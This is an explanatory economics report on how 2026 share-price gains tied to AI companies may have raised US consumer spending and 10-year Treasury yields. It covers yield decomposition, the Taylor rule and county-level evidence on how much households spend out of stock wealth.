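# Stock Market Wealth Effects, Consumer Spending and Bond Yields in the AI Boom

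## Share prices, spending and interest rates: the terms and the boom so far

The wealth effect is the change in household spending caused by a change in the value of what households own. When share prices rise, shareholders are richer on paper, and some spend more. Central banks and bond investors watch the effect because extra spending can push up prices, and central banks raise interest rates to hold prices down. US share wealth has risen by an unusually large amount since late 2022, with much of the gain in companies tied to artificial intelligence. In 2026 the interest rate on long-term US government debt also climbed to its highest level in 24 years. Shareholders' spending may link the rise in share wealth to the rise in rates, but the same boom led to enormous spending on data centers, and oil prices, tariffs and government borrowing were affecting interest rates at the same time.

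### Wealth and spending

Economists usually measure a wealth effect by the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the number of extra cents spent per year for each extra dollar of wealth. A household with an MPC of 3 cents spends $3 more a year when its shares gain $100. It can do this without selling anything, by saving less of its salary. Other households do sell. Peck and Phillips reported in *AI wealth effect* (2026), a newsletter of the news site Axios, that the share of people making net withdrawals from investment accounts had doubled since 2019, based on data from more than 20 million JPMorgan Chase bank accounts.

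Some studies instead report an elasticity, the percentage change in spending for a 1 percent change in wealth. It equals the MPC times the ratio of wealth to consumption. A household that owns $400,000 and spends $100,000 a year has a ratio of 4, so an MPC of 3 cents per dollar gives an elasticity of 0.12. If its wealth rises by 1 percent ($4,000), its yearly spending rises by 0.12 percent ($120). When wealth grows faster than consumption, as it has in the AI boom, the same MPC gives a larger elasticity.

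### What a bond yield consists of

A Treasury bond is a loan to the US government, which pays a fixed amount of interest each year and repays the face value when the bond matures. A bond's yield is the annual return to an investor who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. "The yield" means the 10-year Treasury yield unless another bond is named.

A bond's payments are fixed, so a lower price means a higher yield. A 10-year bond that pays $4 a year on a face value of $100 yields 4 percent to a buyer who pays $100. If the price drops to about $92.30, the next buyer still gets $4 a year and $100 at the end, and earns 5 percent a year. "Yields rose" and "bond prices fell" therefore describe the same event. Analysts measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 4 to 5 percent is 100 basis points. Lenders set mortgage rates by adding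 a markup to the 10-year yield, so changes in that yield affect ordinary borrowers.

There are two common ways to split a bond's yield into parts. One starts from the policy rate, the short-term interest rate set by the central bank. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, the rate on overnight loans between banks, for which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a target range. An investor with money to lend for ten years could lend it overnight, again and again, and earn the policy rate each time. To attract that investor, a 10-year bond has to offer about the average policy rate investors expect over the decade, plus a term premium for the risk that the bond's price falls in the meantime. If investors expect an average of 4.2 percent and want 0.8 percentage points for the risk, the yield is 5 percent. Economists can't observe either part directly, so they estimate both with models.

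A bond yield also splits into a real yield and compensation for inflation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, a Reuters analysis, gave the example of a bond that yields 3 percent when investors expect 2 percent inflation, which makes the real yield about 1 percent. The Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, whose value rises with consumer prices and whose quoted yield is a real yield. Subtracting that yield from the yield on an ordinary bond gives the inflation compensation, also known as breakeven inflation. The two splits overlap, because a higher real yield can come from a higher expected policy rate or a higher term premium, so a rise in real yields does not by itself identify a cause.

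Yields on bonds of different lengths also imply interest rates for future periods, known as forward rates. If a one-year bond yields 4 percent and a two-year bond yields 5 percent, the forward rate for the second year is about 6 percent, because 4 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second average 5 percent. The same arithmetic with 10-year and 20-year bonds gives the forward rate for the ten years that begin ten years from now.

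### Demand, capacity and the policy rate

Aggregate demand is total spending on a country's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. The output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy can produce without rising inflation. It is positive when output is above that level, for instance when firms are outbidding each other for scarce workers. The neutral rate is the policy rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Both the output gap and the neutral rate are estimates.

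Rising share prices are suspected of pushing up bond yields by leading shareholders to spend more, which raises aggregate demand. In an economy with idle workers and factories, output rises to meet the demand and prices need not change much. In an economy with little spare capacity, the output gap widens, inflation picks up, and the Fed raises the policy rate. Investors who foresee this pay less for long bonds before the Fed acts, which raises the yields on those bonds.

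AI investment, meaning company spending on data centers and the computers and network equipment inside them, can start the same sequence without extra spending by shareholders. It can also raise yields through borrowing. The hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies that build most of the data centers, have begun to borrow heavily, and investors may demand a higher return to buy so many new bonds.

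### From late 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, at the end of a bad year for shareholders. US households' shareholdings lost $7.78 trillion in the second quarter of that year, the worst quarter in the figures that Peck and Phillips charted from 2017 on. After that, most quarters brought gains. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calculated that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the launch. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Two-fifths is only a rough guide to AI's part in the boom, since some of the seven would have grown without AI and some companies outside the group have gained from it.

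Bond yields at first fell while share prices rose sharply. The 10-year yield reached 4.98 percent in October 2023, when the Fed was holding its policy rate at 5.25 to 5.5 percent to bring down inflation. By early December 2025, after a series of Fed cuts, the yield was 4.11 percent, according to Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, an article on the data site MKViz. Over those two years, other factors outweighed any effect that shareholders' extra spending had on yields.

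In 2026 both rose. Household shareholdings, including those in mutual funds and workplace pension plans, went from $63 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter. Peck and Phillips put the gain at $10.71 trillion, the largest on record in dollar terms, though it went mostly to the wealthy because the top 1 percent hold about half of all shares. They also cited Federal Reserve research in which each dollar of stock-market wealth adds about a penny of spending. At that rate the second-quarter gain, if it lasted, would add roughly $107 billion a year to consumer spending. Much of the disagreement about the wealth effect is over the size of this rate, and at 3 cents the gain would add $321 billion a year. Furman's figures imply a gross domestic product (GDP) of about $34 trillion, so the two amounts are around 0.3 percent and nearly 1 percent of GDP.

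Profits explain much of the gain. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), the official who manages the Fed's market operations told the committee, which sets the policy rate, at its September meeting that the year's rise in share prices was entirely due to strong actual and expected earnings, and that prices had fallen relative to earnings.

The 10-year Treasury yield rose from the low 4s early in the year to above 5 percent in late summer (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb*, 2026). On September 16 the Federal Reserve's committee voted 12 to 0 to raise the policy rate by a quarter point, to a target range of 3.75 to 4 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 10-year yield passed 5.3 percent in overnight trading before October 1. On Monday, October 5, it closed above 5.3 percent, a 24-year high,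 and US shares set new records the next day (Laidley, *Why Are Stocks and Bond Yields Rising at the Same Time?*, Morningstar, 2026).

The yield fell from that peak to 4.94 percent on October 30, according to Treasury data in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026), and to 4.85 percent in late November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). Share prices fell over the same two months. By December 4 the yield was back at 5.01 percent.

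Vizer's split of the yield, in percent, is as follows:

| Date | 10-year yield | Real yield | Inflation compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4.98 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| December 2025 | 4.11 | 1.85 | 2.26 |
| December 4, 2026 | 5.01 | 2.90 | 2.11 |

The yield was almost the same in October 2023 and December 2026, but its make-up was different. Over the last year of the table it rose by 0.90 percentage points. The real yield rose by 1.05 points and inflation compensation fell, so the rise did not come from fear of a decade of high inflation. In the New York Fed's estimate, which Vizer also reported, about 0.36 points of the rise came from the term premium and about 0.54 from a higher expected path of the policy rate. Other models might divide the rise differently. The policy rate was 3.89 percent, no higher than a year before, because the September increase had only reversed a cut in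 December 2025. So the 0.54 points reflect what investors think the Fed will do over the coming years.

Inflation was above the Fed's target of 2 percent a year, which is based on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The index rose 3.8 percent over the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Without food and energy, it rose 3.3 percent, a three-year high for this "core" rate. Older core rates may not be comparable with later ones because the bureau changed its method at the end of September. Fed staff estimated that the change would cut August's core rate from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. The better-known consumer price index rose 0.4 percent in October alone, but it has no 12-month rate for that month because the government shutdown of 2025 interrupted the collection of prices, as Cameron explained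 in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026), in Newsweek. Inflation was high before the AI boom began, as it had been above target for close to six years, according to Fed chairman Warsh's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

The economy had little obvious slack. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, Xinhua reported in *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Unemployment was 4 percent in November, down from about 4.4 percent in the second half of 2025. The November rate somewhat overstates the strength of the job market, since employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the rate fell while the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Even so, Furman describes the AI boom as hitting an economy already at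 what the Fed considers full employment, where extra spending should raise interest rates. The Fed left its rate unchanged in October, and in early December traders expected a further quarter-point rise at the December 8–9 meeting.

### Other forces on yields

Several factors unrelated to AI were also pushing bond yields up. The federal budget deficit was heading for about 6 percent of GDP, or $1.9 trillion, in 2026, and the Treasury has to sell bonds to cover it. Fed staff attributed most of the past year's increase in inflation to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical conflict, and higher prices for technology goods caused by the AI buildout. The energy costs came largely from the Iran war, which disrupted oil shipments from the Middle East. Yields also rose outside the United States. Robertson found that British and German 10-year real yields were around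 their highest in more than a decade in August, and one investor he quoted thought spending on defense, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI did.

AI investment was also large enough to matter. Furman put it at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and their peers had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double what they sold in all of 2025. The Fed's market manager said that market commentators' reasons for higher term premiums included competition for capital from AI borrowers, geopolitics and uncertainty over the Treasury's buybacks of its own bonds. Some strategists pointed to stronger economic growth instead. Jeffrey Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial told Laidley that it accounted for most of the rise in rates. He may well be right, but the growth could have come from several sources, including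 shareholders' spending.

The yield rose by 0.90 percentage points in a year. How much of that rise came from shareholders spending their gains, how much from AI investment and the borrowing that funds it, and how much from other causes?

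## Theory: how a rise in share prices could raise bond yields

A rise in share prices could raise bond yields in five steps: shareholders spend more, their spending sets off further spending, inflation rises, the central bank responds, and investors revise their expectations of future policy rates. The overall effect is the product of the effects at each step, so one weak step is enough to make it small.

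### Why shareholders spend only a few cents per dollar

Economists usually explain spending out of wealth with two related theories from the 1950s, Milton Friedman's permanent-income hypothesis and the life-cycle hypothesis of Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg. In both, people set their spending by what they can afford over many years, so a sudden gain raises spending only a little in any one year. Suppose a couple who expect to live another 30 years gain $100,000 on their shares. If they plan to leave nothing behind, they can spend $3,333 more each year, or about $4,500 if the money earns 2 percent a year above inflation. If they want to leave the whole gain to their children, they can spend only the 2 percent return, $2,000 a year. The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is therefore roughly 2 to 4.5 cents per dollar of gain.

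Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, built a formal version of this reasoning. Shareholders in their model spend a fixed fraction of their lifetime wealth each year:

spending = discount rate × (value of future wages + value of shares)

The discount rate measures how much less people value spending next year than spending now. The marginal propensity to consume (MPC), which is the rise in yearly spending from a dollar of extra share wealth, therefore equals the discount rate. "Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" estimates the MPC at 3.2 cents by comparing US counties, which is close to the yearly discount rates that economists usually assume.

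People spend much more of an unexpected cash payment than of a share gain, even if they have high incomes. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Shareholders may be less short of cash than other people, so they aren't putting off purchases until they have the money. Or they may be like everyone else but find share gains harder to spend, because selling triggers taxes and many don't follow the value of their portfolios closely.

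Easier credit and lower precautionary saving could raise the MPC above what the simple theory predicts. A bigger portfolio is better collateral, so its owner can borrow more cheaply and spend without selling shares. People who save in case of illness or job loss also need to save less once their portfolio has grown. Both effects should be strongest for households with modest savings. Most shares belong to wealthy households that already have ample reserves and access to credit, so neither effect is likely to add much to national spending.

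The effect on spending also depends on why share prices rose. If they rose because companies are going to earn more, shareholders can afford to spend more. If prices rise only because investors now accept lower returns, a retiree who lives on dividends gets the same dividends as before and is no better off. The Fed's market manager attributed this year's gains to strong earnings, which give shareholders the best reason to spend.

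Selling shares doesn't take money out of the stock market as a whole, because every share sold has a buyer. When a retiree sells shares to pay for a kitchen, the buyer hands over cash that he could have spent or kept in the bank. Total spending rises because households save less of their income or borrow more. A family that takes home $150,000, saves $20,000 and gains $100,000 on its shares would, at 3.2 cents per dollar of gains, spend $3,200 more and save $16,800. The national accounts don't count share gains as income, so this shows up as a lower saving rate.

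Households also adjust their spending slowly. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that local jobs and pay began to respond one or two quarters after a rise in share prices, and that the effect leveled off after four to eight quarters. A gain that disappears within a few months would therefore have little effect on spending. On that timetable, the $10.71 trillion gain in the second quarter of 2026 would have its full effect between mid-2027 and mid-2028, if it lasts.

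The same marginal propensity to consume out of wealth now has a larger effect on total spending because Americans have more wealth relative to their income. Household wealth has risen from about 4.5 times yearly disposable income in the 1970s to about 7.5 times, according to *Central Banks, Stock Markets, and the Real Economy* (Caballero and Simsek, 2024), a review of research on monetary policy and asset prices. If people spent 3.2 cents of each additional dollar of wealth, including housing wealth, a 10 percent rise in wealth would have added 1.4 percent of disposable income to spending in the 1970s and would add 2.4 percent today.

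### How the extra spending spreads

When a shareholder whose shares have risen spends more at a restaurant, some of that money goes to the waiters, who spend part of their wages elsewhere. If people spend a third of each extra dollar on US goods and services, the first dollar leads to another 33 cents of spending, then 11 cents and so on, for a total of $1.50. The ratio of the total to the first dollar, here 1.5, is called the multiplier. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 for a US county, based on studies of local government spending.

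The national multiplier could be larger, because money that leaves one county for goods made in another still counts toward national output. Caballero and Simsek's review describes a simplified economy in which workers own no assets and spend everything they earn. Output then equals asset owners' spending divided by capital's share of income, so the multiplier is 3 if that share is a third. That value is extreme, since real workers save, pay taxes and buy imports.

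A multiplier requires idle capacity, and its size depends on how the central bank responds. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues expect the national multiplier to exceed the local one when the central bank leaves its interest rate alone. If the central bank raises the rate, some spending elsewhere in the economy disappears, which makes the multiplier smaller and could in principle reduce it to zero.

### From demand to inflation

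The Phillips curve, named after the economist William Phillips, links the output gap to inflation. A simple version is:

inflation = expected inflation + slope × output gap

If the slope is 0.2, output 1 percent above capacity adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation. Economists disagree about the slope, and it may well be steeper when few workers are looking for jobs.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated how much wages rise when higher demand increases hours worked. In the counties they studied, a 1 percent increase in hours came with a 0.9 percent increase in wages over two years. They estimated that the same increase in hours nationally would come with a 1.5 percent increase in wages, using assumed values for how readily people work more when pay rises, among other things. At that rate, a 2.5 percent increase in the national wage bill would consist of 1 percent more hours and 1.5 percent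 higher wages. Firms might absorb part of the wage increase through lower profits, but such a large wage response would make it hard to expand demand without inflation.

Higher expected inflation could raise or lower consumer spending. In standard theory, people who expect higher prices buy sooner, which adds to demand. However, *what households think monetary policy does* (2026) found that households that came to expect higher inflation planned to spend less, probably because they wanted a bigger buffer against the cost of living. The survey gave randomly chosen households short factual statements about wages, prices, interest rates and other matters, and used the resulting changes in their beliefs to estimate how each belief affects planned spending. It did not measure actual purchases, but if people act on their plans, inflation would reduce demand somewhat even before the central bank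 responds.

### The central bank's rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that matched the Fed's decisions of the preceding years fairly well:

policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral real rate is the neutral rate minus inflation, and 2 is the inflation target in percent. Suppose the neutral real rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and output is 1 percent above capacity. The formula gives a policy rate of 5 percent (1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5). Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a 1-point rise in inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points, which makes borrowing more expensive even after inflation. A 1-point rise in the output gap adds 0.5 points directly. A well-known variant of the rule puts a weight of 1 on the output gap.

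The Fed's past behavior suggests that it responds to share prices, though not by any formula. Bjørnland and Leitemo, whose work Caballero and Simsek review, found that a 1 percent rise in real share prices raised the federal funds rate by about 4 basis points immediately and 7 after nine months. If that relationship held, a $10 trillion gain on the $63 trillion in shares that households held in the spring, or about 16 percent, would raise the policy rate by 0.6 percentage points at first and 1.1 after nine months. Such a large extrapolation is rough, and some of the measured response may reflect good economic news that would have raised rates anyway.

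Fed officials also appear to believe in the wealth effect. Cieslak and Vissing-Jørgensen studied mentions of the stock market in the minutes and transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Officials treated the market as a cause of economic changes in 38 percent of the mentions and merely as a predictor in only 8 percent. Most of the passages about causes referred to consumption. But their best-known result concerns falling markets. A 10 percent drop in share prices predicted a cut in the policy rate of 1.27 percentage points over the following year. Caballero and Simsek see no reason in theory why the Fed should respond less to gains. They suspect that it looks more worried about losses because most of the large shocks of the past two decades were bad ones.

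Policymakers disagree about how the Fed should respond to an AI boom. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, compared it with the internet boom, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995 faster productivity growth was a surprise, so the economy's capacity grew before demand did and the Fed could keep rates low. By 1999 people expected that growth to continue, and investors and firms were spending in anticipation. Goolsbee thinks the Fed should be more open to raising rates if 2026 resembles 1999. Before he became Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh argued that the extra capacity from AI justified low rates. If the Fed followed Warsh's argument, a given rise in share prices would add less to the policy rate than Taylor's formula implies.

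### From the policy rate to the 10-year yield

The 10-year yield includes the average policy rate that investors expect over the decade. If they raise their forecast of the rate by 0.5 points for three years only, the average rises by 0.5 × 3 ÷ 10, or 0.15 points. If they raise it for all ten years, the yield rises by the full 0.5 points. The effect on the yield therefore depends on how long the extra demand lasts as well as how large it is.

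The term premium can move as well. In their review, Caballero and Simsek cite two studies in which surprise changes in monetary policy affected long-term rates partly through the term premium, so averaging expected policy rates may understate the effect. They also argue that disagreement between the Fed and investors can raise risk premiums, because investors who think the Fed is making a mistake expect bigger swings in asset prices later and want compensation for them.

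### A worked example

As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose a lasting rise in share prices makes US households $10 trillion richer. At an MPC of 3.2 cents per dollar, they spend $320 billion more a year, or about 1 percent of a GDP of $33.6 trillion. If the economy was already at capacity, the output gap rises by about 1 percentage point. With a weight of 0.5 on the output gap, the Taylor rule adds about 0.5 points to the policy rate. If investors expect this to last for three of the next ten years, the 10-year yield rises by about 0.15 points. With a weight of 1, the policy rate rises by about 1 point and the yield by about 0.3. By comparison, the actual 10-year yield rose by 0.90 points in the year to December 4, 2026.

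Each lower row in this table changes one assumption in the example. The last column shows the result with the higher weight on the output gap.

| Assumption | Rise in 10-year yield, weight 0.5 (points) | Rise in 10-year yield, weight 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $320 billion of extra spending, policy rate higher for three years | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The spending has a multiplier of 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
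| The output gap also raises inflation by 0.2 points | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| The policy rate stays higher for five years | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The example also leaves out three things that would make the effect smaller. Shareholders spend part of their gains on imports and foreign travel, which adds nothing to demand for US output. Investors may doubt that the gain will last and so spend less of it. If AI is also raising productivity, capacity grows too, so the output gap rises less.

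A rough check suggests that 1 percent of GDP is on the high side. Fed economists have built an index of financial conditions with weights from FRB/US, the Fed staff's large model of the US economy, and other Fed models. According to Caballero and Simsek's review, the index implies that a 1 percent rise in share prices adds 0.02 percentage points to GDP growth over one year and 0.04 points over two. A 16 percent gain would then add about 0.3 percent to GDP after one year and 0.6 percent after two. Using 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent would change the first row of the table to 0.09 and 0.18.

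### Higher yields work against the boom that caused them

When safe bonds pay more, investors value future profits less, and share prices fall. Shareholders then lose part of the gain that started the process. Mortgage rates follow the 10-year yield, so fewer people buy houses and builders start fewer homes. Some projects are also no longer worthwhile for firms that borrow to invest. All of this reduces demand, which reduces the need for higher rates.

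The response of share prices to interest rates indicates how strong this damping is. Bauer and Swanson, also covered in the review, found that a surprise increase of 1 point in interest rates lowers the S&P 500 index of large US companies by 5.4 percent. A fall of that size would cut households' $74 trillion of shareholdings by about $4 trillion and, at 3.2 cents per dollar, reduce yearly spending by $128 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. With this response included in the worked example and a weight of 0.5, the policy rate settles about 0.4 points higher and the 10-year yield rises by 0.13 points instead of 0.15. With a weight of 1, the policy rate settles about 0.7 points higher and the yield rises by 0.22 points instead of 0.30. Weaker housing and business investment would reduce the rise in the yield further. A rate increase that investors already expect moves share prices less on the day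 it happens, because they have fallen beforehand.

In older textbook models, higher interest rates restrain spending more directly, because saving earns more and households postpone purchases. Crawley and Gamber (2025), in *Household Consumption Does Not Respond Directly to Interest Rates*, tested this with US data from 1970 to 2024. The two Federal Reserve economists took ten published series of economic shocks, including surprise moves in monetary policy, news about military spending, tax changes and advances in technology. For each, they measured how consumption, after-tax labor income, interest rates and returns on financial assets moved over the next four years. They then estimated how much of the movement in consumption interest rates could explain after accounting for labor income.

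Crawley and Gamber found that interest rates have almost no direct effect on consumption. In their model, some households keep out-of-date beliefs about interest rates, and a parameter measures how many, from 0 if everyone is up to date to 1 if nobody ever learns that rates have changed. The best estimate was exactly 1 for eight of the ten shocks, and 0.93 and 0.99 for the other two. Some of these estimates were very imprecise, and for one shock the plausible range ran from 0 to 1. Pooling all ten gave a tight estimate of 1, though that requires all ten series to be valid. A much more flexible method that did not depend on out-of-date beliefs also gave a response close to zero. Crawley and Gamber conclude that higher rates reduce consumption by reducing jobs and pay, probably mostly through lower investment. Their model has no separate role for housing or mortgage debt, and they say it is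 not clear how adding one would change the result.

The study also bears on the wealth effect itself. Crawley and Gamber counted the immediate change in the value of people's portfolios as part of the interest-rate shock, so an estimate of 1 means that households did not respond to that change either. Taken literally, this would leave no wealth effect, but they don't go that far. They cite the usual estimates of around 3 cents and note that people respond much less to changes in asset values than to changes in income. An effect of 3 cents that builds up slowly could easily be too small to detect in national data. The study therefore doesn't rule out a wealth effect, but an MPC of 10 cents or more would be hard to reconcile with its results.

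### Central banks that steer by asset prices

Caballero and Simsek go further than Taylor's rule and treat asset prices as the main tool of monetary policy. In the model in their review, people who own assets spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, so output rises in proportion to the total value of assets. Only one total value makes demand equal to the economy's capacity. If investors push assets above that value, the central bank raises its rate until the total comes back down. The rate it needs is:

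neutral real rate = discount rate + expected growth − risk premium

The risk premium is the extra return that investors require for holding risky assets. If investors come to expect growth to be half a percentage point faster, or require a risk premium half a point lower, the neutral rate rises by half a point.

Share prices can still rise while the total value of assets stays fixed, if bonds lose value. Suppose bonds make up a quarter of all assets and shares the rest. If bonds fall by 1 percent, shares can rise by a third of a percent. Share prices and yields then rise together, but this explanation doesn't fit 2026 very well. Household shareholdings grew by $10.71 trillion in a single quarter, far more than bondholders can plausibly have lost. In the model, either the economy's capacity had grown, people were spending a smaller fraction of their wealth, or the Fed was slow to respond.

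The model also shows why a strong wealth effect can be hard to detect. If the central bank fully offsets the extra demand, the interest rate rises but output and inflation do not change. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues make the same point about their own model. National data could therefore show no link between share prices and consumption even if shareholders spend 3 cents of every dollar they gain.

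Spending responds slowly to asset prices, which complicates the central bank's job. *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Overshooting* (Caballero and Simsek, 2024) models an economy in which only some shareholders reconsider their spending at any moment. After a recession, the central bank lifts asset prices above their normal level so that the few who do reconsider spend enough to make up for the many who don't. Caballero and Simsek calculate that high asset prices in 2021 raised US output in 2022 by about 2.2 percent. When output is above capacity, their model implies that the central bank should push asset prices below normal for a while. In early October 2026, by contrast, share prices set records just after yields had reached a 24-year high.

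Caballero and Simsek also concede that wealth may not drive spending in their model. Shareholders might instead be reacting to interest rates and to the income they expect from their assets, with share prices merely moving at the same time. Crawley and Gamber's results make a direct reaction to interest rates less likely, but they provide little evidence about a reaction to expected income.

### How shares and yields can rise together without a wealth effect

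Good news about growth can raise share prices and yields at the same time, even if shareholders do not spend more. A standard formula sets the value of a share equal to next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return that investors require and the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 7 percent and growth of 5 percent, the share is worth $200. If AI raises expected growth to 5.5 percent and higher interest rates raise the required return to 7.25 percent, the share is worth about $229, or 14 percent more.

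Faster expected growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer want to save less today, while firms want to borrow and build. This makes it hard to measure the wealth effect from share prices and yields. In Caballero and Simsek's formula for the neutral rate, half a percentage point of extra growth raises the rate by half a point whether shareholders spend 2 cents or 5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, so the size of the rise can't be used to work out how much they spend.

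*Global Implications of Brighter U.S. Productivity Prospects* (Federal Reserve, 2024) uses past data to estimate the effects of good news about future US productivity. US share prices rose by 2.9 percent at once and were 4.5 percent higher after two years. Investment was up by 1.7 percent after one year. US real interest rates initially rose by 0.45 percentage points relative to those in the other G7 countries, and about a third of that gap remained after two years. Output per hour barely changed in the first year and a half, so demand and interest rates moved well before the productivity gains arrived. The size of the initial rise in rates is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of 0.15 to 0.69 percentage points. Spending by richer shareholders may be part of the reason rates rose, so these estimates can't rule out a wealth effect.

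Goolsbee similarly argues that expected productivity gains lead to spending before the gains exist, which he calls "counting-the-chickens" behavior. Axios illustrates this with an investor who buys a boat with gains on Nvidia shares, and with a data center project that bids up the price of air-conditioning contractors. Only the boat purchase is a wealth effect, but both add to demand and might lead the Fed to raise rates.

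Higher share prices can also increase investment directly. James Tobin's q is the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to the cost of replacing them. If investors value a data center at $1.20 for every dollar it costs to build, the owner gains by building another one. High share prices also let a company raise the same amount of money by issuing fewer new shares. This effect raises demand without involving households, so it is not part of the wealth effect, but a fall in share prices would weaken both. Caballero and Simsek describe the evidence for the effect on investment as less conclusive than the evidence on consumption. A high q often reflects expected profits that would have led the company to invest anyway.

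The two routes have different implications for policy and forecasts. If yields are high because shareholders are spending more, a fall in share prices should lower yields within a year or two, as spending adjusts. If yields are high because investors expect faster growth, they will depend on whether investors keep expecting it. To measure the wealth effect alone, economists need to compare people who face the same interest rates and hear the same news about growth but own different amounts of shares.

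## County and household data: what people spend from share gains

Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so they tend to rise before the economy does. Suppose investors learn that a new technology will make firms more productive. Share prices jump immediately. Over the next year, firms hire more people and raise pay, so workers spend more, including those who own no shares. In the national figures, spending rises after share prices, even though the gains on shares caused none of the extra spending. Economists call this the leading-indicator problem.

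Share prices and spending can rise together even without a wealth effect. A wave of optimism can lift both, and higher spending raises profits, which raises share prices. Data errors can also look like a wealth effect. Carroll and Zhou (2010) point out in *Measuring Wealth Effects Using U.S. State Data* that if statisticians overstate income, the measured saving rate is too high and the measured ratio of wealth to income is too low. High wealth will then seem to go with low saving even if wealth has no effect on saving.

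Comparing people or places avoids much of the problem, but data on both wealth and spending are hard to find. Of the main US household surveys, one covers wealth but not spending, one covers spending only on food, and one has detailed but noisy spending data and poor information on finances. The two most careful studies therefore rely on tax records.

### Counties with many shares and counties with few

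Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared US counties whose residents own different amounts of stock relative to their pay. If residents of one county own shares worth four times their yearly pay and residents of another own shares worth one year's pay, a 10 percent rise in the market gives the first group a gain of 40 percent of a year's pay and the second a gain of 10 percent. If shareholders spend some of their gains close to home, jobs and total wages at shops and restaurants should grow more in the first county.

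The estimate of each county's stock wealth starts with the dividends residents report on their tax returns, which the Internal Revenue Service totals by county. Dividing dividends by the dividend yield, the yearly dividend per dollar of shares, gives the value of the shares. At a yield of 2 percent, $20 million of dividends implies $1 billion of shares. Older people tend to own shares with higher yields, so the calculation adjusts for each county's age mix. In account records from a discount broker, the yield was about 10 percent above the market average for people 65 and over and about 10 percent below it for people 35 and under.

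Tax returns miss shares held in retirement accounts, roughly a third of all the shares households own. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated these holdings from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of household wealth. They left out traditional pensions that promise a fixed benefit, because a rising market does not make their members richer. They then divided each county's share wealth by its yearly labor income.

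They then assumed that every county earned roughly the national market return, with a small adjustment for age. People often own shares in local companies, and those shares do well when the local economy does well. Using each county's actual gains would have let that link back in. The equation they estimated is:

change in county jobs or pay = effect × (share wealth ÷ yearly labor income) × market return + controls

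The controls matter because counties with more share wealth differ from others in other ways, such as having older residents, more of whom went to college. These differences bias the comparison only if the counties also react differently to something else that happens when the market rises, such as a housing boom. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues therefore compared each county with its own average growth and with other counties in the same state in the same quarter. They controlled for the growth predicted by each county's mix of industries. They also allowed counties with more share wealth to respond more strongly to changes in national labor income, business income, house prices and bond returns. Finally, they dropped the 5 percent of counties with the highest proportion of workers at big firms, since such firms might hire more when their own shares rise. That left about 2,900 counties, observed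 over 92 quarters.

The table shows the effect, in basis points, seven quarters after a gain worth 1 percent of a county's yearly labor income. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Industries | Employment | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 (0.36) | 2.18 (0.63) |
| Shops, restaurants and hotels | 2.02 (0.80) | 3.24 (1.01) |
| Farming, mining and manufacturing | −0.11 (0.64) | 0.71 (0.74) |

These numbers are small because they measure the effect of a small gain. In the example above, the first county's gain is larger than the second's by 30 percent of a year's pay, so after seven quarters its employment would be about 0.23 percent higher and its payroll about 0.65 percent higher.

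The bottom row is the best evidence that shareholders' spending caused the growth. Farms, mines and factories sell mostly to the rest of the country, so they gain little when local residents spend more. If good news about the economy or cheaper finance for firms had caused the growth, these industries would probably have grown too. Their employment did not rise, and the small rise in their payroll could easily be due to chance. Jobs in home building rose sharply, as one would expect if richer residents wanted better houses. Counties with many shares also did not grow unusually fast in the quarters before the market rose.

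This test can't rule out every other explanation. Bonuses in finance and technology rise with the market, and a banker who spends a bonus at a restaurant looks the same in these data as one who spends a share gain. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues allowed counties with many high earners to follow their own path, the effect on total payroll fell from 2.18 to 1.65 basis points, and that on shops, restaurants and hotels fell from 3.24 to 2.83.

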